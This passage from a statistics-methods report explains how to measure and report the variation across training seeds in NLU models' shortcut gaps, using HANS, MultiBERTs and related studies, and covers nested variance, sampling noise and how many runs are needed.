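Aligned scores still have to be measured, because they are not always near 100%. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* also fine-tuned RoBERTa on much smaller training sets, which grew by 3,000 examples per round. The median aligned accuracy was at least 90% in every round, but the scores varied more in the early rounds, when there was less training data. In the focal-loss experiment, BERT's aligned accuracy fell from 99% to 15% as the loss was strengthened, while its conflicting accuracy rose from 7% to 90%. Someone who saw only the conflicting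 scores might have thought that the method had nearly solved the problem.

### What the published HANS summaries imply

McCoy and colleagues do not report the gap for each of their 100 runs, but their summary figures limit how large or small its SD can be. For lexical overlap, the aligned SD is 1 point and the conflicting SD is 12, so the SD of the gap must lie between about 11 and 13. Both SDs are rounded to whole points, which could widen the range to 10 to 14. The negative correlation that Juneja and colleagues found narrows it to between about 12 and 13.

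The highest and lowest scores across runs limit the gap in any single run. The gap cannot be smaller than the lowest aligned score minus the highest conflicting score, even if those two scores came from different runs. For lexical overlap, this gives the lower limit of 38 points mentioned earlier. The gap also cannot be larger than the highest aligned score minus the lowest conflicting score. The table shows both limits for all three heuristics, in percentage points.

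| Heuristic | Mean gap | SD of the gap | No run below | No run above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 68 | 11 to 13 | 38 | 93 |
| Subsequence | 94 | about 2 | 84 | 99 |
| Constituent | 86 | 3 to 5 | 72 | 97 |

Over 100 runs, the mean lexical-overlap gap is 68 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either side, so the claim that the models rely on word overlap is well supported on average. The degree of reliance varies between runs, and the copy that scored 55% on conflicting items had a gap at least 25 points below the mean.

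The limits are less informative for narrower groups of items, where aligned scores are not always near the ceiling. One lexical overlap construction uses conjunctions. In the aligned version, "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" implies that the secretaries saw the actors. In the conflicting version, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not imply that the presidents saw the tourists. The copies averaged 83% on the aligned version, with an SD of 5 points and a range of 72% to 92%, and 45% on the conflicting version, with an SD of 15 points and a range of 12% to 72%. The mean gap is 38 points, but its SD could be anywhere from 10 to 20 points. The lowest possible gap is zero (72% on both versions), so we cannot tell from the printed figures whether every copy had a gap.

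McCoy and colleagues released the weights of all 100 models, along with results for each one. For example, the Hugging Face page for *feather_berts_58* includes a file with that model's HANS evaluation. An evaluator could use such files to calculate the covariance exactly instead of relying on limits.

### How averaging over a whole test set hides the variation

Some papers report a single accuracy for all of HANS, which is the average of six category scores, one for each combination of heuristic and condition. If only the conflicting lexical-overlap score varied, with an SD of 12 points, the overall SD would be a sixth of that, or 2 points. Variation in the other five categories barely changes this if the categories vary independently.

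Zhou and colleagues obtained a similar figure, an SD of 1.5 points for overall HANS accuracy across their ten BERT runs. This is still several times the 0.24 points they found on MNLI, but a reader could easily conclude from it that a model's behaviour on HANS hardly depends on the seed.

Averaging has a second effect when the covariance is negative. For a sum, the covariance term changes sign:

Var(A + C) = Var(A) + Var(C) + 2Cov(A, C)

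A shift from one label to the other counts twice in the gap but cancels out in the sum. In the invented example, the average of the two conditions is 63, 66, 62, 74 and 70 for the five runs, with an SD of 5 points, less than a third of the SD of the gap.

The average also hides the gap itself. The six category means for the 100 copies of BERT average 57%, which looks only slightly better than guessing, although the mean gaps are 68 to 94 points. Averaging the gaps over the three heuristics would also reduce the contribution of a 12-point SD to 4 points, so it is better to report a separate gap for each heuristic.

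### What to report

A report on a gap across runs should include:

- the aligned and conflicting accuracy of every run, listed by seed
- the mean gap and the number of runs
- the SD of the gap, calculated from the per-run gaps
- a 95% interval for the mean gap, with the method used to calculate it
- the lowest and highest gap.

For the invented example, everything except the list of scores fits in one sentence: "Over five runs, the gap averaged 52 points (SD 17.7; 95% t-interval for the mean, 30 to 74; range, 28 to 70)."

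The per-run scores are the most useful item because readers can calculate all the others from them. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) lists a difference score for each of five seeds next to the mean and SD, which shows that the predicted direction held in every run. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained models by reinforcement learning, gives a "dependence gap" for each of three seeds. With one training objective, the gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each run's effect was statistically significant against its own controls, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. The mean is +0.03 and the SD 0.09, which gives a 95% t-interval from about −0.20 to +0.26. Someone who trained only one of these models would have found a significant effect but could not have seen that its direction depended on the seed.

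Each number after a ± sign needs a label. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) specifies that its error bars show the SD between runs with different seeds rather than a standard error. In the invented example, the standard deviation is 17.7 points and the standard error is 7.9.

If there are too many runs to list in the paper, the scores can go in a public file, and the paper can give the correlation between scores in the two conditions. Miller recommends publishing correlations for comparisons between models. They are also useful here because readers can calculate the SD of the gap from the correlation and the two SDs. In the invented example, the correlation is −0.997.

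A scatter plot can show all of this at once, with one point per run, aligned accuracy on one axis and conflicting accuracy on the other. Schütz and Gegenfurtner recommend using the same scale on both axes and drawing the diagonal where the two scores are equal. The farther a run lies from the diagonal, the larger its gap. They also draw the interval for the mean difference perpendicular to the diagonal, so readers can check whether it reaches the diagonal and do not mistake it for the error bar of either condition.

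## Choosing which sources of randomness to vary

An SD across runs reflects only the random choices that differed between those runs. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained model, so their 12-point SD on conflicting lexical-overlap items measures the variation from fine-tuning that model again. It doesn't include variation from pretraining BERT with a new seed. Evaluators therefore have to decide before training which random choices to vary and which to hold fixed, based on the claim they are testing.

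### Where the randomness comes from

A fine-tuning seed usually controls the output layer's starting weights, the data order, and dropout if the recipe uses it. LoRA adds pairs of small matrices to the model. Usually one matrix in each pair starts at random values, which the seed also sets, and the other starts at zero. A researcher can give each source of randomness its own seed.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* did this for BERT. On each of three small tasks, it combined 25 sets of starting weights for the output layer with 25 data orders, and on a larger task 15 with 15, for 2,100 runs in all. The two sources mattered about equally. On a paraphrase task scored from 0 to 1, the SD over all 625 runs was 0.061, and holding either source fixed lowered it only to 0.058 or 0.059. Most of the variation therefore came from particular combinations of weights and order, and changing just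 one of the two would have revealed nearly all of it. (Some runs on this task failed to learn anything, which accounts for part of the SD.)

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* that data order mattered far more than starting weights. They trained small networks on census records and photographs of faces, and measured the gap in error rates between women and men. Over 50 runs, the gap varied as widely when they changed only the data order as when they changed everything, and much less when they changed only the starting weights. These networks were trained for 300 passes through their data, compared with three for BERT, so the starting weights may have had time to lose their influence. An evaluator who wants to know how much a gap varies, and not why, can change all the fine-tuning randomness together.

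Pretraining has its own starting weights, this time for the whole model, and its own data order. Repeating it produces a new base model (a pretrained model that others can fine-tune). Finally, a trained model that generates text may pick its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question without any retraining.

### Matching the sources to the claim

| Claim | Hold fixed | Vary |
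|---|---|---|
| This released model relies on the shortcut. | The trained model | Nothing in training, only the sampled answers if the model generates text |
| Fine-tuning this base model on this data produces models that rely on the shortcut. | The base model and the fine-tuning recipe | The fine-tuning seed |
| This architecture or pretraining method leads to models that rely on the shortcut. | Both recipes | The pretraining run and the fine-tuning seed |

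One objection to retraining is that only the deployed model matters, since nobody will use the others. This is correct for the claim in the first row, because results from other seeds don't make the released model's flaws more acceptable or the measurement of them more accurate.

The objection fails once someone draws a conclusion about models other than the one tested. A company may retrain its model on new data and assume that the old test still applies. Another team may copy the recipe because the published model had a small gap, or a paper may credit that small gap to a new training method. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on a diagnostic set describes an individual trained model, and that more general comparisons need several seeds.

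The claim in the second row suits the many people who fine-tune the same public base model. They all download the same file, so the base model is not a source of randomness for them. The 100 copies of BERT are good evidence for this kind of claim, but weaker evidence about BERT as a design.

### Pretraining effects and fine-tuning effects

When a claim covers several pretraining runs, each fine-tuned model's gap has three parts:

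gap = overall mean + pretraining effect + fine-tuning effect

The overall mean is the average gap over all the models the recipe could produce. The pretraining effect is the difference between a base model's average gap and the overall mean, and every model fine-tuned from that base shares it. The fine-tuning effect is the difference between a single run's gap and its base model's average. Statisticians call this a nested model because each fine-tuning run belongs to only one base model.

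Here is an invented example with three base models, each fine-tuned four times.

| Base model | Gaps of the four runs (points) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66, 70, 74, 78 | 72 |
| B | 54, 58, 62, 66 | 60 |
| C | 42, 46, 50, 54 | 48 |

The estimated overall mean is 60 points and the pretraining effect of base model A is +12. A's third run has a gap of 74, which is 60 + 12 + 2.

Suppose an evaluator has only base model A and fine-tunes it 20 times. If the runs vary as much as the four in the table, with an SD of 5.2 points, their mean will be near 72, with a 95% interval from about 70 to 74. That is a good estimate for base model A, but it is about 12 points too high for the pretraining method. The evaluator could not detect this error from the data, because all 20 runs contain the same +12. Fine-tuning base model A more times would narrow the interval without removing the error.

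Using several base models helps only if the analysis accounts for them. If the evaluator treats the 12 gaps as independent, the standard error of the mean is 3.2 points and the 95% interval runs from 53 to 67. But the gaps come from only three base models, so the standard error should be calculated from the three models' averages (72, 60 and 48), which have an SD of 12. Dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of 6.9 points. With so few base models, the 95% interval then runs from 30 to 90.

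The same data give an estimate of each variance. The fine-tuning variance is the average of the variances within each base model, here 26.7. The variance of the three averages is 144, but this overstates the pretraining variance, because an average of four runs still contains some fine-tuning noise. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by subtracting the variance of that noise. In the example, this is 26.7 divided by four, or 6.7, which leaves a pretraining variance of about 137, or 84% of the total variance.

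We can use the two variances to calculate how precise other designs would be. The variance of the estimated overall mean is the pretraining variance divided by the number of base models, plus the fine-tuning variance divided by the total number of runs. Each design below uses 20 runs.

| Base models | Fine-tunings of each | Standard error of the overall mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11.8 |
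| 2 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.9 |

Fine-tuning twenty base models once each gives the most precise estimate of the mean gap. However, this design yields only one gap per base model, so it cannot separate the variance between base models from the variance between fine-tuning runs. Separating them requires fine-tuning some base models at least twice.

### Gender shortcuts and stress tests in five BERTs

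D'Amour and colleagues used a nested design. They pretrained the larger version of BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times per task, giving 100 models per task.

Two of the tasks tested for shortcuts based on gender. In one, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared its rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and did the same for many other professions. For each model, they then correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each profession in US labour statistics. A model that ignores gender would have a correlation near zero. The correlations for the 100 models ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

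The other task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences where the wording determines the answer but a model might rely on the stereotype instead. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing one model's seeds produced about as much variation as changing the model type. On both tasks, a model's ordinary score poorly predicted its gender correlation.

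For natural language inference, the researchers fine-tuned the five base models on MNLI and tested them on HANS and on a set of stress tests that add spelling errors or irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true". Accuracy on ordinary MNLI items from the training genres ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4% and had almost no correlation with accuracy on HANS (0.07).

D'Amour and colleagues report F ratios to show how much the pretraining seed mattered. Their main text defines F as the variance between pretrainings divided by the variance within them, but their table captions invert the ratio. The p-values show that the main text is right. For HANS, F is 4.95 and the p-value is 0.001, which matches a standard F test on five groups of 20 with the between-group variance in the numerator. A large F therefore means that models from different pretrainings differ systematically.

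The standard F ratio multiplies the variance of the base models' averages by the number of fine-tunings per base model. F is therefore about 1 if pretraining has no effect, and otherwise grows with the number of fine-tunings. Subtracting 1 from F and dividing by the number of fine-tunings per base model gives an estimate of the ratio of pretraining variance to fine-tuning variance. For HANS, an F of 4.95 with 20 fine-tunings per base model gives 3.95 divided by 20, so pretraining contributes about 0.2 times as much variance as fine-tuning, not five times as much. The last column of the table gives this estimate for the published F ratios.

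| Measure | F | Estimated share of variance due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI, training genres | 1.71 | 3% |
| Accuracy on MNLI, other genres | 20.18 | 49% |
| Accuracy on HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| Accuracy with added negation phrases | 19.62 | 48% |
| Accuracy with spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% |
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 30% |
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 7.91 | 26% |

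The negation and spelling rows use items from the training genres. A source can account for a large share of the variance and still have a small effect. On MNLI's other genres, pretraining accounts for about half the variance, but the 100 models all scored within 0.9 points of each other.

On HANS, most of the variation apparently came from fine-tuning, which supports the earlier studies' choice to vary fine-tuning seeds. But the estimate is very rough because it comes from only five base models. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the pretraining share runs from about 3% to 67%. The estimate is also for a single HANS accuracy, and the share for a gap could differ.

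The five base models also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, which tests whether a language model prefers stereotyped completions of a text, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. The scores of the top six models on the public leaderboard spanned a smaller range, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

### The MultiBERTs checkpoints

Few evaluators have the computing resources to pretrain many models. Each of the 25 MultiBERTs took about four and a half days to pretrain on 16 of Google's TPU chips, even though they use the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes. Sellam and colleagues released all 25, so anyone who can fine-tune them can now vary the pretraining seed. They also released 28 checkpoints from earlier in pretraining for each of five models, so evaluators can check when a difference between seeds appears.

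Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on MNLI five times. On conflicting HANS items, two models from the same base, which differed only in fine-tuning seed, gave different answers 11.7% of the time. This rose to 18.1% for models from different bases, whose pretraining seeds also differed. Accuracy on these items varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Pretraining mattered more in their study of gender bias, which used a pronoun task like that of D'Amour and colleagues. They averaged the correlation with labour statistics over five runs for each of the 25 base models, and these averages had an SD of 0.11. When they instead averaged random sets of five runs, ignoring which base model each run came from, the SD was 0.05. The variance between base models was about five times what it would have been if pretraining made no difference. One likely reason is that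 they froze BERT's weights and trained only a small classifier on top, so the later training could not alter what each base model had learned.

The checkpoints also make comparisons between methods more precise. Sellam and colleagues continued the pretraining of each base model on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns, then compared each model with its own original. The mean correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Since both versions share a base model, much of the pretraining effect cancels out in the comparison. (They provide a method called the Multi-Bootstrap for calculating the uncertainty of such results.)

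### How far 278 pretraining seeds diverge

The largest set of repeated pretrainings comes from a synthetic task. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) pretrained a small language model 278 times on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by code names and never gave their coordinates, so the model had to learn a map from the geometry alone.

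Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. They measured generalization as accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions, counting answers within 10 degrees as correct.

The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Most models learned the fine-tuning task itself, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions of the kind they had trained on, and models that never generalized scored as well on those questions as models that generalized. Picking base models by low pretraining loss worked about as well as picking at random, since two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best.

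All 278 models were fine-tuned with the same seed. To find out how much that seed mattered, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the base models with 14 seeds each. The best base model scored between 0.34 and 0.45 with every seed, and the two worst never exceeded 0.10. Pretraining accounted for 90% of the variance, but this figure is inflated because they had picked the seven to cover the whole range from bad to good. In a random sample of 43 base models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, pretraining accounted for 74% of the variance, and the SD was 0.036 between base models and 0.021 between fine-tunings of the same base model.

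The fine-tuning seed mattered most for base models in the middle of the range. One of them scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on the seed. The nested model is usually fitted with a single fine-tuning variance for all base models, which in a case like this is only an average. An evaluator who chose a very good or very bad base model would conclude that fine-tuning seeds hardly matter.

Yang and Park also tested whether a good pretraining seed does well because of its starting weights or its data order. They combined the starting weights of ten seeds with the data orders of all ten and pretrained the 90 new combinations. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other orders nor how well its order did with other weights. As with the output layer in fine-tuning, performance depended on the combination, so varying only one of the two would not identify starting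 weights or data orders that are consistently good or bad.

The base models apparently differed in their internal representations. When Yang and Park trained two poor base models to imitate the internal activations of a good one, and continued this during fine-tuning, the poor models' accuracy rose from below 0.10 to about 0.28. Training them to imitate only the good model's outputs made no difference.

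The researchers repeated part of this work with Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, which has ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people and cities, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.54 across those of the 410-million-parameter model. Each Pythia model had only one fine-tuning run, so these ranges combine variation from pretraining and fine-tuning. Imitating a better model's activations also helped here, raising the accuracy of the worst of the smaller models from 0.22 to 0.40.

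These experiments show that base models with nearly equal losses can differ in ways that fine-tuning does not erase. But they measure generalization, and a model can fail to generalize without following a shortcut. For example, a model with two separate maps, one for each region, would fail on the mixed questions. The experiments also had no aligned and conflicting conditions, so the 74% figure does not estimate how much of the variance in a gap comes from pretraining.

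### Why studies disagree about pretraining

Zhong and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes, fine-tuned every base model five times, and checked whether each run got each ordinary test item right. Fine-tuning contributed two to eight times as much variance as pretraining. On MNLI, the ratio was about two for the smallest model and six for the largest.

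But their variances describe individual items, and changes on individual items can cancel out. Two of their largest models from the same base disagreed on 8.6% of MNLI items, yet the SD of overall accuracy was only 0.2 points. A gap changes only when many answers change in the same direction, so a source that flips answers more or less at random can account for most of the variance on single items while hardly affecting the gap. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the shares from the gaps themselves.

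"Pretraining" can also refer to different things. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* studied where cognitive biases in language models come from, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Like a gap, each bias score is a difference between two conditions, here a prompt with the misleading element and one without it. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds for each combination, then scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

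Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 0 means hardly at all and 1 means completely, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by data scored 0.03. Both separations were weak, and only grouping by base model was better than chance. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Scores for individual biases also varied between fine-tuning seeds, sometimes from near zero to much higher, so a single run would not have measured them reliably.

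OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training data, and the study used one pretraining run of each. Its results therefore support the claim that the choice of base model matters more for these biases than the choice of instructions, but they cannot show how much the biases would change if someone pretrained OLMo again with a new seed. For the same reason, testing BERT and RoBERTa cannot replace testing two pretraining runs of BERT.

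### Variation from sampling the answers

The BERT models in this report pick the label with the highest score, so the same trained model gives the same answer to a question each time. Models that generate text often choose each word at random, according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how often they choose less probable words, and a seed fixes the random draws. In a paper about such models, "ten seeds" may mean ten training runs, or one trained model that answered the questions ten times.

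Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, studied only the variation from sampling. They ran nine models, each with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on mathematics tests with 20 seeds per model, without retraining. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on two competitions that have only 30 and 40 questions. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of accuracy on 30 questions cannot exceed about 9 points if a model's answers to different questions are independent.

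The variation was large enough to change conclusions. On one competition, the reported improvements from several new training methods over a DeepSeek model fell within the range that model's scores covered through sampling alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small.

Sampling noise is a smaller problem on a large diagnostic set. With 5,000 items in each condition, as HANS has for each heuristic, the SD from sampling is at most 0.7 points per condition and 1 point for the gap, under the same independence assumption. With 30 items in each condition, the SD for the gap could be as high as 13 points.

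Asking a model each question several times and averaging the results reduces sampling noise, but not the effect of pretraining or fine-tuning. If an evaluator samples each fine-tuned model only once, the apparent fine-tuning variance includes sampling noise. Repeating the questions for a few of the models shows how much of that variance is due to training.

Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all the sampling noise, but it may also change the behaviour under study. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature between 0 and 1, a model's average accuracy changed by up to 15 points. An evaluator testing a claim about a deployed model should therefore use the temperature at which people run it. Hardware can also affect accuracy. One unchanged model's accuracy on the 30-question competition differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. An evaluator who compares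 seeds should run all the tests on the same equipment, so that differences between machines are not mistaken for differences between models.

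## Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Three runs can show that a training recipe sometimes produces a large gap. But they give a very poor estimate of how much the gap varies, and they can easily miss an outcome that occurs in one in five runs.

### How uncertain an SD is

Suppose the gaps of three runs have an SD of 10 points. If gaps are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true SD (the SD over all possible runs) is about 5 to 63 points.

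| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the observed SD | Interval if the observed SD is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5 to 63 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 29 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 7 to 18 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 8 to 13 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 9 to 12 |

These multiples come from the chi-square distribution. Here s is the observed SD, σ is the true SD and n is the number of runs. The squared distances of the gaps from their mean add up to (n − 1)s², and this sum divided by σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. According to standard tables, 2s²/σ² falls between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments with three runs. Solving for σ gives a lower limit of s√(2/7.38), or 0.52s, and an upper limit of s√(2/0.051), or 6.3s. The upper limit is so high because the gaps from three runs are often close together by chance, even when the true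 SD is large.

With 100 runs, the SD can be estimated fairly precisely. The BERT copies' SD of 12 points on conflicting lexical-overlap items implies a true SD of roughly 11 to 14.

The calculation fails if the gaps are skewed or form two peaks. Minitab's statistics software guide *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test* describes the chi-square method as extremely sensitive to departures from normality. Unlike the t-interval for a mean, it does not become reliable as runs are added. Suppose 80% of runs have a gap of 80 points and the other 20% have no gap. The true SD is 32 points, but three runs will all have the same gap 52% of the time, which makes the observed SD and both ends of the interval zero.

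Something similar may have happened with RoBERTa-large on BoolQ. The chi-square interval for the SD from the original five runs has an upper limit of 0.7 points, about a tenth of the SD later measured from ten runs.

Another common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed runs. It does not assume a normal distribution, but it cannot produce an outcome that none of those runs had. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) tested it on reinforcement learning in *How Many Random Seeds?*. When they compared an algorithm with itself using five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

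### How easily a few runs miss a minority outcome

If 20% of runs avoid the shortcut, the chance that three independent runs all use it is 0.8³, or 51%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Share of runs that avoid the shortcut | Chance of seeing none in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 10 runs | Runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
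| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

An evaluator who sees no exceptions in n runs can still estimate how common exceptions could be. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the share of exceptions at which the chance of seeing none is 2.5%. This gives 71% for three runs, 52% for five and 37% for eight. So even if all five runs follow the shortcut, half of all runs could still avoid it. All 100 copies of BERT had a lexical-overlap gap of at least 38 points, so the upper limit on the share of runs with a smaller gap is 3.6%.

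Three runs are sometimes enough to reveal different outcomes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. With one seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed. A researcher who trained only one of these models could have drawn any of three conclusions about label noise. Three runs are too few to estimate how common each outcome is.

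### Sample size for comparing two methods

When an evaluator compares the mean gaps of two methods, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n), where n is the number of runs per method and σ is the SD between runs, assumed equal for both. At the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the test would detect it only half the time. To detect it 90% of the time, the true difference has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger, 3.24 in all. (The chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power. For 80% power, replace 1.28 with 0.84.) Solving for n gives

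n = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to be able to detect. The formula treats σ as known and uses the normal distribution, so a t-test usually needs about one more run per method.

BERT's lexical-overlap gap has an SD of about 12.5 points, so detecting a 20-point reduction takes 9 runs per method. Detecting a 10-point reduction takes 33 runs per method and a 5-point reduction takes 132, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Estimating a single mean gap to within 5 points either way would take 27 runs.

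*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applied the formula to its 35-billion-parameter model. The researchers fine-tuned it three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of 1,000 Greek questions, an SD of about 4.4 points. With that SD, the formula gives about 11 runs per method for a 6.3-point effect and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect, both of which exceeded the researchers' budget.

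This study measured accuracy rather than reliance on a shortcut, so its SD is unsuitable for planning an experiment on gaps. It does show how imprecise an SD estimated from three runs can be, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take about 3 runs per method at the lower end of that interval and about 400 at the upper end. Even this range assumes a normal distribution, whereas the researchers suspect that the low score reflects an occasional failure.

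The SD also depends on what you measure. In the same three runs, the models always reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* calculated how many seeds would be needed to detect a change of 0.5 in the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among speaker groups. It would take 3 seeds when speakers are grouped by gender, 5 by ethnicity and 94 by accent, though the researchers consider these figures accurate only to an order of magnitude. A pilot study therefore has to measure the gap itself, on the main experiment's model and data.

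### Planning from a pilot study

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about 10 seeds. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because underestimating the SD leads to too few runs in the main experiment. In one of their examples, the comparison needs 17 runs per method, but a five-run pilot that underestimates the SD by 40% would lead to only 7. If results are normally distributed, about one in six five-run pilots underestimates the SD by at least 40%.

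Medical statisticians have the same problem with small pilot trials. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes a remedy, which is to plan with an upper confidence limit for the SD instead of the observed value. The remedy's inventor recommends the 80% limit, which makes the main experiment large enough in at least 80% of cases. This means multiplying the observed SD by 2.1 after a three-run pilot, but by only 1.18 after a 20-run pilot. With the larger multiplier, the Greek study's SD of 4.4 points would become 9.3, and the 6.3-point effect would need 46 runs per method instead of 11.

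### Why test questions do not count as runs

Testing on more items gives a more precise accuracy for each trained model, but it doesn't show how other training runs would perform. Suppose an evaluator trains three copies of BERT and tests each on HANS's 5,000 conflicting lexical-overlap items. Treating the 15,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for the mean accuracy. But the answers come from only three models, and accuracy has an SD of 12 points between runs, so the standard error for the training recipe's average accuracy is 12/√3, or 6.9 points.

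*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* shows this with real data. When the researchers enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for a single model's error-rate ratio became nine times narrower, but the SD between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models change when reinforcement learning rewards their answers at random. They trained hundreds of models and tested each on 200 questions. Their rule is that "training seeds are the units of replication", so eight runs count as eight observations however many questions each model answers. They also compared two training settings at three starting points, using the same five seeds each time. For the overall comparison, they averaged each seed's results over the three starting points, which left five observations instead of fifteen.

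Copies of a model saved at different times during one run do not count as separate runs either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the same run.

### The smallest p-value that five pairs allow

Two methods can share seeds, so that each run of one is paired with a run of the other. Suppose a new method reduces the gap by 12, 8, 15, 5 and 10 points in five such pairs. If the methods did not really differ, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Ronald Fisher's sign-flip test therefore goes through all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs and counts those whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Only two qualify, the observed combination of five reductions and the one with five increases, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

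In a two-sided sign-flip test with n pairs, the p-value cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) notes. With five pairs the minimum is 0.0625, however large the differences are, so the test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level. Fisher demonstrated the test on Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), that dataset has 15 pairs and therefore 32,768 combinations of signs.

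Mao and colleagues ran into this limit repeatedly. When the reward depended on correct answers, all five runs improved, by 83 points on average, but a sign test, which has the same minimum, still gave a p-value of 0.0625. In another comparison, the later of two starting points led to better results in all four pairs, by 26 points on average, with a p-value of 0.125. A p-value above 0.05 in such a small experiment is therefore no evidence that the effect is small.

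A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equivalent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot with three paired seeds and differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069. Researchers can claim that there is no important difference only if the whole interval lies within limits they set in advance.

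A t-test on the five invented reductions gives a p-value of about 0.004. The p-value can be this low because the t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five runs are too few to confirm that. The sign-flip test assumes only that the differences are independent and would be symmetric around zero if the methods were equivalent. If the runs are unpaired and use different seeds, the evaluator can shuffle the method labels instead. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008.

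### When runs are expensive

Most evaluators cannot do thirty runs of a large model, but they can do most of the repetition on smaller ones. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* used three to five seeds for its controlled models of up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three for those of 163 and 431 million. Small models can show whether a gap is sensitive to the seed, but their SD may not apply to the large model, because even BERT and RoBERTa, which share an architecture, had very different SDs on the same HANS items.

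Released models can also save most of the cost. The 100 BERT copies need no further training, and the 25 MultiBERTs need only fine-tuning.

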